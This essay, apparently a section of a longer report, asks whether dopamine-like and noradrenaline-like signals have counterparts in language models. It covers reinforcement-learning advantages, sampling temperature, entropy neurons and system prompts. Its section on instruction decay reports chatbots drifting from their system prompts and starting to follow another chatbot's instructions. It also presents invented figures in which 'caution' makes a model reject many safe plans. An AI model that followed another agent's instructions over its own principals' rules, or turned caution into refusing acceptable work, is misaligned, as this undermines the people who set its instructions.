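A signal can come from an ordinary language model's own condition even if anyone with the model's weights and the transcript could calculate it. The transcript includes the model's own earlier output, and the criterion only requires that the system set the signal's level, which a system as predictable as a thermostat can do.

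### Three factors at a synapse

Unlike hunger, which ends when an animal eats, surprise ends when the animal learns. Once an animal has learned that a tone predicts water, water arriving after the tone no longer surprises it. In such loops, the neuromodulator helps cause the learning that later reduces its release.

In the simplest theories of learning, a synapse strengthens when the neurons on both sides of it are active together. This rule, called Hebbian learning, doesn't take success into account. Suppose a rat turns left in a maze and finds food a second later. The connections that produced the turn should become stronger, but by then the neurons involved may have stopped firing, and many others have fired.

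Frémaux and Gerstner (2016), in *Neuromodulated Spike-Timing-Dependent Plasticity, and Theory of Three-Factor Learning Rules*, review a solution in which joint activity leaves a temporary mark, called an eligibility trace, at the synapse. The trace does not change the synapse's strength by itself. A neuromodulator has to arrive before the trace fades. The three factors are activity before the synapse, activity after it, and the neuromodulator. Since the trace combines the first two, the rule is

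$$\Delta w = \eta \, M \, e$$

where $\Delta w$ is the change in the synapse's strength, $\eta$ is the learning rate, $M$ is the modulator and $e$ is the eligibility trace. For example, let the learning rate be 0.1, and let the trace start at 1 and fade exponentially with a time constant of one second.

| Synapse and outcome | Trace | Modulator | Change in strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active, better than expected after 1 second | 0.37 | +0.5 | +0.018 |
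| Active, better than expected after 3 seconds | 0.05 | +0.5 | +0.0025 |
| Active, worse than expected after 1 second | 0.37 | −0.5 | −0.018 |
| Inactive, better than expected | 0 | +0.5 | 0 |

The trace determines where learning takes place, so the modulator can reach every synapse and still change only the right ones. A signal with almost no detail can therefore help an animal learn something very specific.

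Theorists predicted traces of roughly 0.2 to 2 seconds before anyone had measured them well. *Eligibility Traces and Plasticity on Behavioral Time Scales* (Gerstner, Lehmann and colleagues, 2018) reviews the experiments that followed. Yagishita and colleagues activated synapses in the striatum and stimulated dopamine fibres at different times. The synapses grew if dopamine came during the activity or up to about a second afterwards, but not if it came two seconds before or four seconds after. In the cortex, He and colleagues found that noradrenaline could turn a trace into strengthening after a delay of five seconds but not ten. Serotonin turned a different trace into weakening after 2.5 seconds but not five. The brain can therefore use separate chemicals for strengthening and weakening, which the equation represents with the sign of a single number.

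Gerstner and colleagues also distinguish this rule from backpropagation, the standard method for calculating how much each weight in an artificial network contributed to an error. Backpropagation gives each neuron its own error signal, whereas all neurons in the basic three-factor rule share one value of $M$. A backpropagated error affects learning, but it fails the reach criterion for the same reason as glutamate.

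### Dopamine as a prediction error

The best-known candidate for $M$ is dopamine, and the usual account of what it represents is reward prediction error. Bech, Crochet and colleagues (2023), in *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning*, give the standard formula:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V_{t+1} - V_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at time $t$, and $V_t$ is the total future reward the animal expects at that time. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. After each step, the animal's estimate $V_t$ changes by $\alpha\delta_t$, where $\alpha$ is a learning rate.

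Suppose a drop of water is worth 1 and, for simplicity, $\gamma$ is 1. An unexpected drop gives an error of $1 + 0 - 0 = 1$. After the animal has learned that a tone predicts the water, the tone raises the expected reward from 0 to 1 and gives an error of 1. The water then gives an error of $1 + 0 - 1 = 0$. If the water doesn't arrive, the error is −1.

In 1997, Schultz, Dayan and Montague pointed out that dopamine neurons in monkeys behaved almost exactly like this. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) reports that 55 to 80 percent of the recorded neurons fitted the pattern. Steinberg and colleagues later showed that the signal could cause learning. If a rat already knows that one cue predicts food, it normally learns little about another cue presented at the same time, because the food isn't a surprise. When they stimulated the rats' dopamine neurons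 in this situation, the rats did learn about the added cue.

Later evidence has narrowed the theory but not overturned its central finding. In *Distributional coding of associative learning in discrete populations of midbrain dopamine neurons*, Avvisati, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024) recorded dopamine axons in four parts of the striatum while mice received a fully predicted reward. The axons hardly responded in two of the regions, as the theory requires, but responded strongly in the other two. Dudhabhate and Costa list harder cases, including learning that depends on dopamine but involves no reward. They think the field may be moving towards a broader theory in which dopamine signals errors in many kinds of prediction.

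In Burke and colleagues' experiment, mice with ten times as long between trials learned to lick in response to a tone after 8.8 trials on average, compared with 94 for the other mice. Both groups needed about the same total time, so nine-tenths of the rewards in the group with more frequent trials seem to have added nothing to learning. A standard prediction-error model can fit this result by giving each group its own learning rate, but it doesn't explain why the learning rate should be proportional to the time between rewards. Burke and colleagues favour a model called ANCCR, in which a reward triggers learning about the cues that came before it.

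The dispute continues. Some researchers found that extra rewards weakened a learned association more when no cue preceded them, and took this as evidence against ANCCR. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* replies that animals may treat two cues for the same reward as partly equivalent, so a reward that follows one cue can protect what they learned about the other. Naoshige Uchida's group has found a circuit that could calculate prediction errors. *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit* (Mesa, 2026) reports that stimulating certain striatal neurons in mice caused a burst of dopamine activity followed by inhibition, even in untrained mice. This pattern approximately subtracts what just happened from what is happening now, as the prediction-error formula requires. Vijay Namboodiri, who proposed ANCCR, told Mesa that the result does not "totally rule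 out" his model.

This dispute matters little for the fifth criterion, because on either account dopamine changes how much an animal learns from an experience. The two accounts differ on what determines the dopamine signal, which is a question about state dependence.

### Doya's four parameters

In 2002, the neuroscientist Kenji Doya extended the theory to all four of the main neuromodulators. He proposed that each one represents or controls a particular quantity in a reward-learning algorithm:

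| Neuromodulator | Quantity | What it determines |
|---|---|---|
| Dopamine | Prediction error, $\delta$ | The direction and size of the correction |
| Serotonin | Discount factor, $\gamma$ | How much delayed rewards count |
| Noradrenaline | Inverse temperature, $\beta$ | How consistently the animal chooses the best-looking option |
| Acetylcholine | Learning rate, $\alpha$ | How far each error changes the estimates |

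The proposal made the old idea that neuromodulators "set the brain's mode" precise enough to test. Later experiments have supported parts of it, but not its strict separation of roles among neuromodulators. Frémaux and Gerstner note that acetylcholine is necessary for plasticity in sensory cortex. But dopamine also seems to affect the learning rate. In *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action*, Coddington, Lindo and Dudman (2023) found that a model in which dopamine sets the learning rate fit their mouse data better than one in which it supplies the error.

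The results for noradrenaline are also mixed. In Su and colleagues' recordings, the activity linked to switching spouts fits a role in exploration, but axon activity in the frontal cortex mostly tracked reward prediction error, which Doya assigned to dopamine. Uchida's circuit suggests that the balance of excitation and inhibition onto dopamine neurons may help determine how much delayed rewards count, though serotonin could still influence that balance. Frémaux and Gerstner had already warned that chemicals and functions need not match one to one, because a combination of neuromodulators could carry each functional signal.

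Doya's table is a poor guide to naming parts of a language model. It doesn't justify calling a number acetylcholine just because that number controls a learning rate. His more general idea, that a few widely shared signals control how a system learns and chooses, has held up better.

### One number for every weight

The training of language models includes a very close match to the three-factor rule. In reinforcement learning, a model writes a reply, and a person or program gives it a score. A method called policy gradient then makes high-scoring replies more probable. Its basic update is

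$$\Delta\theta = \eta \, A \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x), \qquad A = R - b$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the weights and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives reply $y$ to prompt $x$. The gradient $\nabla_\theta$ shows how to change each weight to make that reply more probable. The advantage $A$ is the score $R$ minus a baseline $b$, usually an estimate of the expected score.

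The resemblance to neuromodulation has a mathematical basis. Frémaux and Gerstner describe how theorists derived one family of three-factor rules from policy gradient, in which the neuromodulator represents the reward minus a baseline. *Distinguishing Learning Rules with Brain Machine Interfaces* (2022) gives a similar derivation for an artificial recurrent network. The baseline is optional in that derivation, but it can make the updates less erratic. If two replies score 10 and 11, an update without a baseline strengthens both, while an update with a baseline of 10.5 weakens the first and strengthens the second.

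The soup example shows what the advantage contributes. The model chose "hot", which had a probability of 70.5 percent, over "salty" at 25.9 percent and "cold" at 3.5 percent. To keep the arithmetic short, the example treats the three logits as the weights and uses a learning rate of 0.1.

| Token | Gradient | Change if $A = 0.5$ | Change if $A = -0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| hot | +0.295 | +0.015 | −0.015 |
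| salty | −0.259 | −0.013 | +0.013 |
| cold | −0.035 | −0.002 | +0.002 |

The gradient contains everything specific about the words, and the advantage sets the size and direction of the whole update. In a real model, the same advantage multiplies the gradient for billions of weights. Some methods estimate a separate advantage for each token, but each one still applies to every weight. A biological synapse can form an eligibility trace from local activity, while computing a language model's gradient requires backpropagation through the whole network.

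With the boundary drawn around the training process, including whatever gives the scores, the advantage does well on four criteria:

- **Reach:** One number affects the update to every weight.
- **Modulation:** It changes nothing where the gradient is zero, and someone who knew only the advantage could not work out which words had become more probable.
- **State dependence:** Suppose a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and the baseline is the model's average score on that question. A correct answer has an advantage of 0.75 when the model succeeds a quarter of the time, but only 0.1 when it succeeds nine times in ten. The same answer with the same score therefore has less effect as the model improves.
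- **Influence on learning:** It determines how much the model learns from each reply, and in which direction.

The advantage is weakest on duration. The training program calculates it, typically uses it for one update or a few, and then discards it, so its ratio on the update clock is about one. The changed weights last much longer, but if they counted toward the signal's duration, glutamate would pass the duration test too, because it also helps cause lasting changes in synapses. Under the core-and-grades rule, the advantage is therefore a strong counterpart of a dopamine teaching signal but a doubtful case of neuromodulation in general.

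The advantage is absent when people use the finished model. Normally, no program compares the model's replies with a baseline, and the network has no input that could receive an advantage. The advantage's past effects remain in the weights, just as a synapse may stay strong long after the dopamine that helped strengthen it has gone. Even if researchers found "dopamine neurons" in a language model, whose activity followed a prediction error, those neurons would not multiply any weight change during use. The exception is a system that keeps training on its own answers while people use it, because it still uses the advantage to update its weights.

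### Does learning within a context count?

A model with fixed weights may play an invented game badly before a user explains the rules and well afterwards. Whether it has learned the game depends on the definition of learning. Dudhabhate and Costa recount that early experiments led many psychologists to define learning as a progressive change in observable behaviour, and by that definition the model has learned.

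The mathematics of attention gives a better reason to say yes. Consider a simplified attention head without the softmax, which weights each value $v_j$ by the match between the query and the key, $k_j \cdot q$. Its output is

$$\sum_j v_j\,(k_j \cdot q) = \Big(\sum_j v_j k_j^\top\Big)\,q$$

The part in brackets is a matrix that multiplies the query, just as a layer's weights multiply its input. Each new token adds $v_j k_j^\top$ to this matrix, which is a product of two activity patterns, much like a Hebbian weight update. If a signal $m_j$ multiplied each addition, the update would have the same form as the three-factor rule. The softmax in an ordinary transformer makes the equivalence inexact, but the context still works somewhat like a set of temporary weights.

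The argument against calling this learning is that the temporary matrix disappears along with the explanation, leaving no lasting change. Similarly, a person who can follow a recipe only while reading it hasn't learned to cook the dish. Frémaux and Gerstner, like most neuroscientists, link learning to long-lasting changes in synapses.

Both answers are reasonable, but they describe different timescales, so a tester should report learning within a context separately from changes to the weights. The tester could also mistake a change in performance for a change in learning. To avoid this, the tester can raise the candidate signal only while the model reads the rules and return it to normal before the game starts. Any difference in play must then come from what the model stored while reading. Grove and colleagues used similar timing when they silenced dopamine neurons in mice after the animals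 had finished drinking. The mice then failed to learn which of two fluids had rehydrated them better.

### Neuromodulation without learning

Some neuromodulatory effects involve no learning. *Neural basis of hunger-driven behaviour in Drosophila* describes a dopamine neuron in flies that becomes more active the longer a fly goes without food. This neuron makes sugar-sensing neurons respond more strongly, so the fly extends its proboscis more readily towards something sweet. When researchers silenced the dopamine neuron, hungry flies responded less to sugar, and when they made it more excitable, even fed flies responded more.

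A change in excitability can still affect learning, even if the neuromodulator doesn't act on the mechanisms of plasticity. Frémaux and Gerstner include rules in which the neuromodulator acts on the receiving neuron's activity and does not multiply the change in the synapse. For example, if a neuromodulator doubles a neuron's response from 4 pulses to 8, and the eligibility trace is proportional to that response, the synapse will change twice as much.

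The fifth criterion is too easy to meet during training if indirect influence counts, because almost anything that alters a language model's activity, including a prompt or a steering vector, also alters the gradient. A stricter test is whether the signal still changes the update when the gradient is held fixed. The advantage passes this test because doubling it doubles the update, while a prompt fails because it affects learning only through the gradient.

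The strict test isolates direct control of learning, but the fly's dopamine neuron would probably fail it, even though its level tracks hunger and it clearly affects how the fly responds to taste. This is another reason to grade mechanisms on how much they influence learning rather than require that they do.

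## Does sampling temperature qualify?

Sampling temperature is a natural first candidate because one number changes the character of everything a model writes. The comparison comes from the theory that noradrenaline changes the gain of neurons, a role that Doya translated into the inverse temperature of a learning algorithm. For logits $z_i$ and temperature $T$, a language model's sampler gives token $i$ the probability

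$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

With three tokens whose logits are 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are:

| Temperature | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |

As the temperature approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding, in which the program always takes the most likely token. As the temperature rises, the three probabilities approach one third each. Their order never changes, because the odds of one token against another are $e^{(z_i - z_j)/T}$, which stays above 1 whenever the first token has the higher logit. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes temperature as controlling the entropy of the output, a measure of how evenly the probability spreads over the options, without changing their ranking.

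### An exact gain change, one token at a time

The best argument for counting temperature as modulation is that it leaves the ranking of tokens fixed. Temperature also passes all three tests of modulation. A temperature of 0.5 has exactly the same effect as the signal that doubled the model's sensitivity to tone in the earlier product review example, so it passes for the same reasons.

However, temperature is only guaranteed to preserve the order of the options for each token, and it can still change the order of complete answers. Suppose a model recommending a meal starts with "Soup" 60 percent of the time and "Rice" 40 percent. After "Soup", it continues with "today" or "tonight" equally often, and after "Rice" it continues with "today" 90 percent of the time. At a temperature of 1, the most likely complete answer is "Rice today", at 36 percent, ahead of "Soup today" at 30. At a temperature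 of 0.5, "Soup today" overtakes it, 35 percent to 30.

Temperature can also affect whether an answer is right. *Adaptive Decoding via Latent Preference Optimization* (Dhuliawala, Kulikov and colleagues, 2024) tested Meta's Llama 3.0 8B Instruct on school mathematics problems. The model solved 81.6 percent of them with greedy decoding and 78.3 percent at a temperature of 1. This is a weak objection to calling temperature modulatory, because temperature doesn't supply any particular wrong answer.

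### No effect inside the network

Temperature does much worse on reach. For a given text, changing the temperature doesn't change the output of any attention head or feed-forward block at any position. The sampler divides the logits by the temperature after the last layer has finished, when the keys and values for that position are already in the cache. Temperature can change later activations only by changing which tokens the sampler picks.

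Temperature acts on a single readout at the end of the network, the logits, so it lacks wide reach even though it rescales all of them at once (50,257 in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model). Similarly, a drug that acted only where nerves meet muscles could affect every movement an animal makes without acting directly on any circuit in its brain. Extending the boundary to include the sampler would still leave temperature far from wide reach, because it adds only one more component that temperature affects.

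Whether temperature meets the duration criterion depends on whether reapplying the same value counts as persistence. A setting of 0.7 can stay in place for a whole conversation, longer than the choice of any one token, but only because a program applies it again for each token. If someone changes the setting after token 100, the sampler chooses token 101 at the new value, and the old value influences that choice only through the earlier tokens it helped select.

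Sometimes the provider sets the temperature instead of the user. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) requested greedy decoding from every model it tested, but 33 models rejected or ignored the request and used their providers' decoding settings. Either way, the value comes from outside the network.

### Can a model infer its own temperature?

Since temperature does not act on the activations, a model can find evidence of it only in the words it has already produced. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) tested whether Google's Gemini Pro 1.0 could use this evidence. When they asked only for an estimate, the model usually denied having a temperature. They then asked it to write a short sentence about elephants and judge its temperature from that sentence. At a temperature of 0.5, it wrote that elephants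 are the largest land animals and concluded that its temperature was low. At 1.5, it wrote a much stranger sentence and concluded that its temperature was high.

Comșa and Shanahan count this as a minimal form of introspection, which they define as an accurate report causally linked to the internal state it describes. They offered the examples as conceptual analysis and did not measure how often the model was right.

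Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, replied that the definition is too generous. Someone who wakes up and reads a thermometer that another person used on them learns their own temperature, but not by introspection. Song and colleagues require a process that gives the model more reliable information about itself than an outsider could get with the same amount of computation or less. They asked four GPT and Gemini models for factual, ordinary or "crazy" sentences at temperatures from 0 to 2. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting. In a second experiment, the models were no better than chance at telling low temperatures from high ones, and they were no more accurate on their own sentences than on another model's.

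A model could, in principle, estimate its temperature better than an outsider who saw only the text, because it could compare the text with its own logits. With logits of 2, 1 and 0, for example, the third token is about 12 times as likely at a temperature of 2 as at 0.5, so even one unlikely token is evidence of a higher temperature. The four models showed no sign of estimating their temperature better than an outsider could, although their architecture doesn't rule it out.

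### Decoders that choose the temperature

A fixed temperature doesn't depend on the model's state, but several teams have built decoders that vary it. *Let it Calm* (2025) describes a schedule that starts high and falls as the answer gets longer, so the temperature depends on the answer's length and not on the model's state. *Exploring Multi-Temperature Strategies for Token- and Rollout-Level Control in RLVR* (2025) describes a rule that uses higher temperatures for reasoning tokens and lower ones for tokens that state knowledge, but people wrote that rule in advance.

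Dhuliawala and colleagues added a small network to a language model and trained this network to choose the sampling temperature. It reads the final hidden state, which is the residual stream vector after the last layer, and picks one of six temperatures from 0 to 1. To train it, they generated several answers at different temperatures, scored them, and adjusted the small network to favour the temperatures that produced the best answer over those that produced the worst. They did not change the language model's own weights.

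The small network learned to choose low temperatures for mathematics and high ones for stories. When every sentence of a story had to begin with "Ab", the average temperature it chose was 0.21 for the first token of each sentence and 0.55 elsewhere. The gains in quality were modest. On general instructions, the version that chose one temperature per answer won between 51 and 55 percent of comparisons with fixed temperatures, and on school mathematics it only matched greedy decoding.

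In *Look Inward to Explore Outward*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) let the temperature carry over from one token to the next. At each token, their added network uses the hidden state to set the probability of a change, and a random draw determines whether the change happens. If it does, the network draws a new temperature between 0.6 and 1.5. Otherwise the old value stays. If the chance of a change were one in ten at every token, a value would last ten tokens on average. Because these draws are random and do not appear in the text, nobody could calculate the current temperature from the transcript and the weights. In this respect, the temperature is more like the level of noradrenaline in a cortex than like anything in an ordinary model.

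The memory seems to help. On three mathematics benchmarks, a four-billion-parameter model averaged 50.8 percent when it changed its temperature occasionally and 47.9 percent when it drew a new one at every token. On a wider set of six benchmarks, it averaged 40.9 percent, compared with 39.6 percent for the best fixed temperature. The learned temperature was higher for harder problems and at words such as "assume" and "consider", and lower during calculation.

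Both designs can meet the fourth criterion if the system is defined to include the network, the added part and the sampler. They also form a loop, since the temperature affects the next token, which changes the hidden state, which helps set the next temperature. The evidence would be stronger if the published comparisons kept a request fixed and changed what came before it, but they vary the problem instead. Neither design improves reach, because a learned temperature still acts only after the last layer.

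### What temperature lets a model learn

In ordinary use, temperature changes no weights. During reinforcement learning, it helps determine which answers, called rollouts, the model produces, and a score can reinforce only an answer that the model has produced. Take the three tokens with logits of 2, 1 and 0 again, and suppose only the third leads to a correct solution. If $p$ is its probability, the chance of at least one correct answer in a group of eight is

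$$1 - (1-p)^8$$

That is 12 percent at a temperature of 0.5, 53 percent at 1, and 81 percent at 2. When all eight answers are wrong, each score equals the group average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

Measurements from 2025 support the idea that too low a temperature limits learning:

- *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) compares rollouts at 0.6 and 1.0. At 0.6, the entropy either started extremely low or fell almost to zero within about 100 training steps, and learning eventually stagnated.
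- *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) compares 0.6, 0.85 and 1.0. The middle value gave the best benchmark results.
- *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) compares 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 for training an eight-billion-parameter model to write code. Higher temperatures gave better results but risked instability, with entropy rising out of control.

Zhou and colleagues also trained their four-billion-parameter model at three fixed temperatures. It averaged 37.6 percent after training at 0.6, 38.5 at 1.0 and 39.6 at 1.2. But they tested each version at its own training temperature, so the differences reflect both what the model learned and how it sampled its answers. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) calls temperature sampling the most basic form of exploration and notes that it doesn't systematically encourage deep or structural exploration.

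In these experiments, temperature affects learning indirectly, so it fails the stricter version of the fifth criterion, under which a signal must change the update even when the gradient is held fixed. *TGRL* (Lin, Wang et al., 2026) gives temperature a more direct role. Its method samples several answers to each question at a low temperature and several at a high one, then compares each score with the average of the whole group. Suppose half the answers come from each temperature, and the average score is 0.25 at the low one and 0.75 at the high one. A correct high-temperature answer, with a score of 1, is then 0.5 above the group average but only 0.25 above the high-temperature average. So when exploring at the high temperature raises the average score, the method reinforces correct high-temperature answers more than it would if it compared them only with other answers sampled at that temperature.

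The method then multiplies the advantage at each token by a weight, which is larger where switching between the two temperatures would change the next-token probabilities more. Only the high-temperature answers update the model, so changing the low temperature would change the weights, and with them the update, even if the answers, scores and gradient stayed the same. The mechanism therefore passes the strict test. A 32-billion-parameter model trained with this method averaged 70.2 percent on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 68.6 for the best competing method. However, the researchers set both temperatures, and the mechanism exists only during training.

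### Entropy neurons, a counterpart inside the network

Some language models contain neurons that do nearly the same job as temperature. A neuron here is one of the numbers inside a feed-forward block, together with the vector it adds to the residual stream when it is active. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, worked out how these "entropy neurons" operate:

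1. The neuron becomes active in the last feed-forward block and adds its vector to the residual stream.
2. The vector lies almost entirely in directions that the unembedding matrix maps close to zero, so it has very little direct effect on the logits. In GPT-2 Small, about a dozen of the stream's 768 dimensions are like this.
3. The addition makes the stream's vector longer, so the final normalization divides it by a larger number.
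4. The part of the vector that determines the logits shrinks, the logits move closer together, and the model becomes less confident.

If $s$ is the length of the part that determines the logits and $n$ is the length of the part that the output layer nearly ignores, and the two are at right angles, the effect is roughly that of a temperature of

$$T_{\text{effective}} = \frac{\sqrt{s^2 + n^2}}{s}$$

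This leaves out the learned offsets in the normalization. With $s = 4$ and $n = 3$, the total length is 5 and the effective temperature is 1.25, so logits of 2, 1 and 0 become 1.6, 0.8 and 0.

To test this explanation, Stolfo and colleagues replaced each neuron's activation with its average value and measured the change in the model's prediction error, first letting the normalization scale change and then holding it fixed. For 100 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 Small, the two results were about the same. For six entropy neurons, holding the scale fixed removed much of the effect, and in some cases nearly all of it. They found similar neurons in models from several other families, including Llama 2 7B.

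These neurons respond to activity elsewhere in the network. Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small passages of 100 tokens, each repeated once. During the repetition, the model became very confident, and several entropy neurons changed their activity. When the researchers capped one neuron's activity at its average from before the repetition, the entropy of the output fell by up to 70 percent, which showed that the neuron had been holding down the model's confidence. The neuron made correct predictions slightly worse but made confident mistakes less severe. Its activity dropped when the researchers disabled attention heads that detect repetition, so those heads were helping to control it.

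In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025), Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues replaced the normalization in GPT-2 models with a fixed scaling and briefly retrained the models. In GPT-2 Medium, altering the three strongest entropy neurons then had no effect on prediction error, as the explanation requires. The model also became overconfident, although Baroni and colleagues suspect that the loss of these neurons' effect was only part of the reason. The neurons also seem to be stable. According to *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025), they are nearly identical before and after the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

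Unlike temperature, entropy neurons can change which token ranks first. In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) gave models false statements, such as that Paris is the capital of Italy, and then asked them to complete the same sentence. They used greedy decoding, so changing the temperature could not have altered any answer, but fixing 12 entropy neurons at their average values in Phi-1.5 altered a few. Among prompts where the model had given neither the true answer nor the false one from the text, 2.5 percent switched to copying the text, compared with 0.3 percent when the researchers fixed random neurons. Where the model had originally given the true answer, it kept it 99.5 percent of the time. Entropy neurons therefore mostly, but not exclusively, change the model's confidence.

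The network sets the level of entropy neurons itself, which gives them one clear advantage over a fixed temperature, but their reach is no wider. The last feed-forward block adds their output after the last attention block, so no other head or block receives it and no later position can attend to it. Their effect therefore ends with the current token unless earlier layers activate them again. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) accordingly treats them as adjusting confidence at the output rather than as part of how a model represents its confidence while it forms an answer.

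### The verdict

For a fixed temperature, the boundary here includes the network and its sampler. For a learned temperature, it also includes the added network. For entropy neurons, it includes only the network. The last row also covers training.

| Criterion | Fixed temperature | Learned temperature | Entropy neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | No | No | No |
| Duration | Yes, but only because a program reapplies it | Yes, when a value carries over between tokens | Only while earlier layers keep them active |
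| Modulation | Yes | Yes | Mostly |
| State dependence | No | Yes | Yes |
| Influence on learning | None in use, usually indirect in training | None in use, indirect in training | None in use, at most indirect in training |

Sampling temperature is an adjustable gain on the model's output, and a learned temperature or an entropy neuron lets the system adjust that gain itself. None of the three counts as neuromodulation under the core-and-grades rule, because the rule requires reach, which they lack.

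## Do prompts qualify?

A temperature setting acts only after the network has finished computing, whereas a prompt is present from the start and the network can use it at every later step. Most chatbots run with a system prompt, standing instructions that the developer puts before the user's first message. Even one as short as "Be cautious" can change a model's answers about medicine, money and code.

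### How two words reach a whole conversation

The keys and values for "Be cautious" enter the KV cache once, during prefill, and the attention heads in every layer can draw on them at each later token. For a head at position $t$, let $\pi_t$ be the total attention weight on the system prompt's tokens. The head's output is

$$\pi_t\,\bar v_{\text{prompt}} + (1-\pi_t)\,\bar v_{\text{rest}}$$

where each $\bar v$ is a weighted average of the values from that part of the text. If $\pi_t$ is 0.1, a tenth of the output comes from the prompt, and the contribution of everything else shrinks to nine-tenths of what it would have been. A prompt therefore adds something of its own and turns down the rest, even within a single head.

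The prompt also affects later tokens indirectly. Tokens in the user's message attend to it, which changes their keys and values. The 500th token can then be affected by "Be cautious" by attending to the user's message, even if it doesn't attend to the prompt itself.

A prompt at the start of the text has wide reach by the earlier measure, because it can affect nearly every head and feed-forward block at every later position. Some heads respond much more than others, though. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) describes a transformer that had to recall a codeword from earlier in its text. Four heads in the first layer gave the codeword's position 42 to 95 times as much attention as an even spread would have, while the other heads in that layer gave it 2 to 18 times as much. This unevenness doesn't count against reach, since noradrenaline also affects some regions far more than others.

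The requirement that the signal be low-dimensional is harder to meet. It depends on how many numbers are needed to describe the prompt's effects, not how many the prompt adds to the cache. In the 32-layer model from the earlier cache calculation, each token adds 65,536 numbers, so even a three-token prompt adds almost 200,000. A tester could write a series of prompts from "Be slightly cautious" to "Be extremely cautious" and check whether one number per prompt predicts the changes across heads and layers. If so, the instruction is low-dimensional. Ten pages of company policy would fail this requirement because they contain hundreds of separate messages.

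### Does an instruction wear off?

The system prompt normally stays in the context for the whole conversation, and each new token can attend to it again. Its influence therefore lasts largely because later tokens keep attending to it, though that influence can weaken even while the prompt remains.

In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) made two copies of a chatbot talk to each other, each with its own system prompt, such as "Always reply in French." At every round, they replaced one chatbot's message with a test question and used a short program to score whether the other's answer still followed its system prompt. In 200 conversations between copies of Meta's LLaMA2-chat-70B, the chatbots' adherence to their own prompts declined markedly within eight rounds, and they began to follow each other's instructions.

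The team suspected that attention was responsible. In the head they plotted, from a smaller LLaMA2 model, attention to the prompt stayed nearly flat while the chatbot wrote a reply, then dropped sharply between turns. If the head had spread its attention evenly, the share going to a 20-token prompt would have fallen gradually, from 20 percent at token 100 to 2 percent at token 1,000. Artificially increasing the attention to the prompt gave a better trade-off between obedience and general performance than two other remedies, which is some evidence that attention matters.

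Some newer models still have this problem. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, ran 4,416 trials on 12 models that were investigating a simulated software fault. Early on, each model read a file with eight style rules. Mistral Large 3 obeyed a ban on bullet points in 73 percent of trials at turn 5 and 33 percent at turn 16, yet it included a required incident number every time. Gemma 4 31B broke almost no rules. One possible reason bans and requirements differ is that every reply with the incident number gives the model another example to copy, while a missing bullet point is much less conspicuous.

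Gamage attributes the effect to attention being diluted as text accumulates, but length explains only part of it. In the two models that had a suitable control, the content of the added text (descriptions of software tools) accounted for 62 to 100 percent of the effect. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) also provides evidence against length as the explanation, though it measures success at long tasks rather than obedience to a prompt. In ordinary runs, each doubling of the number of steps cut the odds of success by about 36 percent. Padding the context did not significantly change that rate, and compressing the context increased the drop to 50 percent.

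Some apparent fading of a prompt's effect comes from vague wording. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) reports that GPT-5-Mini strayed from its assigned goal under a loosely worded system prompt but pursued the goal consistently when the prompt spelled out how to use its budget. Fading is also often reversible. *ContextEcho* (2026), a test of 23 models on long coding sessions, found that even leading models can drift from their usual manner, but a single corrective intervention restored it on nearly every measure.

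Fading does not disqualify prompts on duration, since the effects of neuromodulators fade too. Gamage estimates that Mistral Large 3's obedience to the ban fell below half after about 10.6 turns (uncertainty range 5 to 17), so the effect lasted roughly ten times as long as a single turn. A more worrying difference is that a fixed prompt cannot strengthen itself when distractions increase. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites an argument by Patel and colleagues that transformer attention lacks this kind of executive control altogether.

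### Stating a fact and setting a manner

Modulation is the hard criterion for prompts, because an instruction and the material it applies to both consist of tokens. The network processes both through the same keys and values, so it has nothing like the slow receptors that help anatomists recognize a modulator. A prompt can also dictate the answer. If the system prompt is "Answer 'no' to every question", the user's question hardly matters.

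The prompts "The last ferry leaves at 6 pm" and "Be cautious" give different results under the no-input test. The tester asks when the last ferry leaves, a question that contains no information about the time. The ferry prompt produces "6 pm" by itself, and without it the model could only guess, so this prompt drives the answer. "Be cautious" supplies no time, and it should have little effect on a request to spell "ferry".

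The interaction test doesn't distinguish "Be cautious" from the ferry prompt. "Be cautious" should matter more for a question about mixing medicines than for one about spelling, and the ferry prompt also affects some questions and not others.

The content test does separate them. If the tester randomly changes the departure time between 5, 6, 7 and 8 pm, anyone who knows the prompt can predict the answer about the ferry. For "Be cautious", the result depends on how the model puts caution into practice. Suppose it has to judge whether 100 plans are safe, and half of them are. These invented figures show how often it answers "no":

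| | 50 unsafe plans | 50 safe plans | All plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Caution as closer checking | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Caution as a bias towards "no" | 48 | 27 | 75 |

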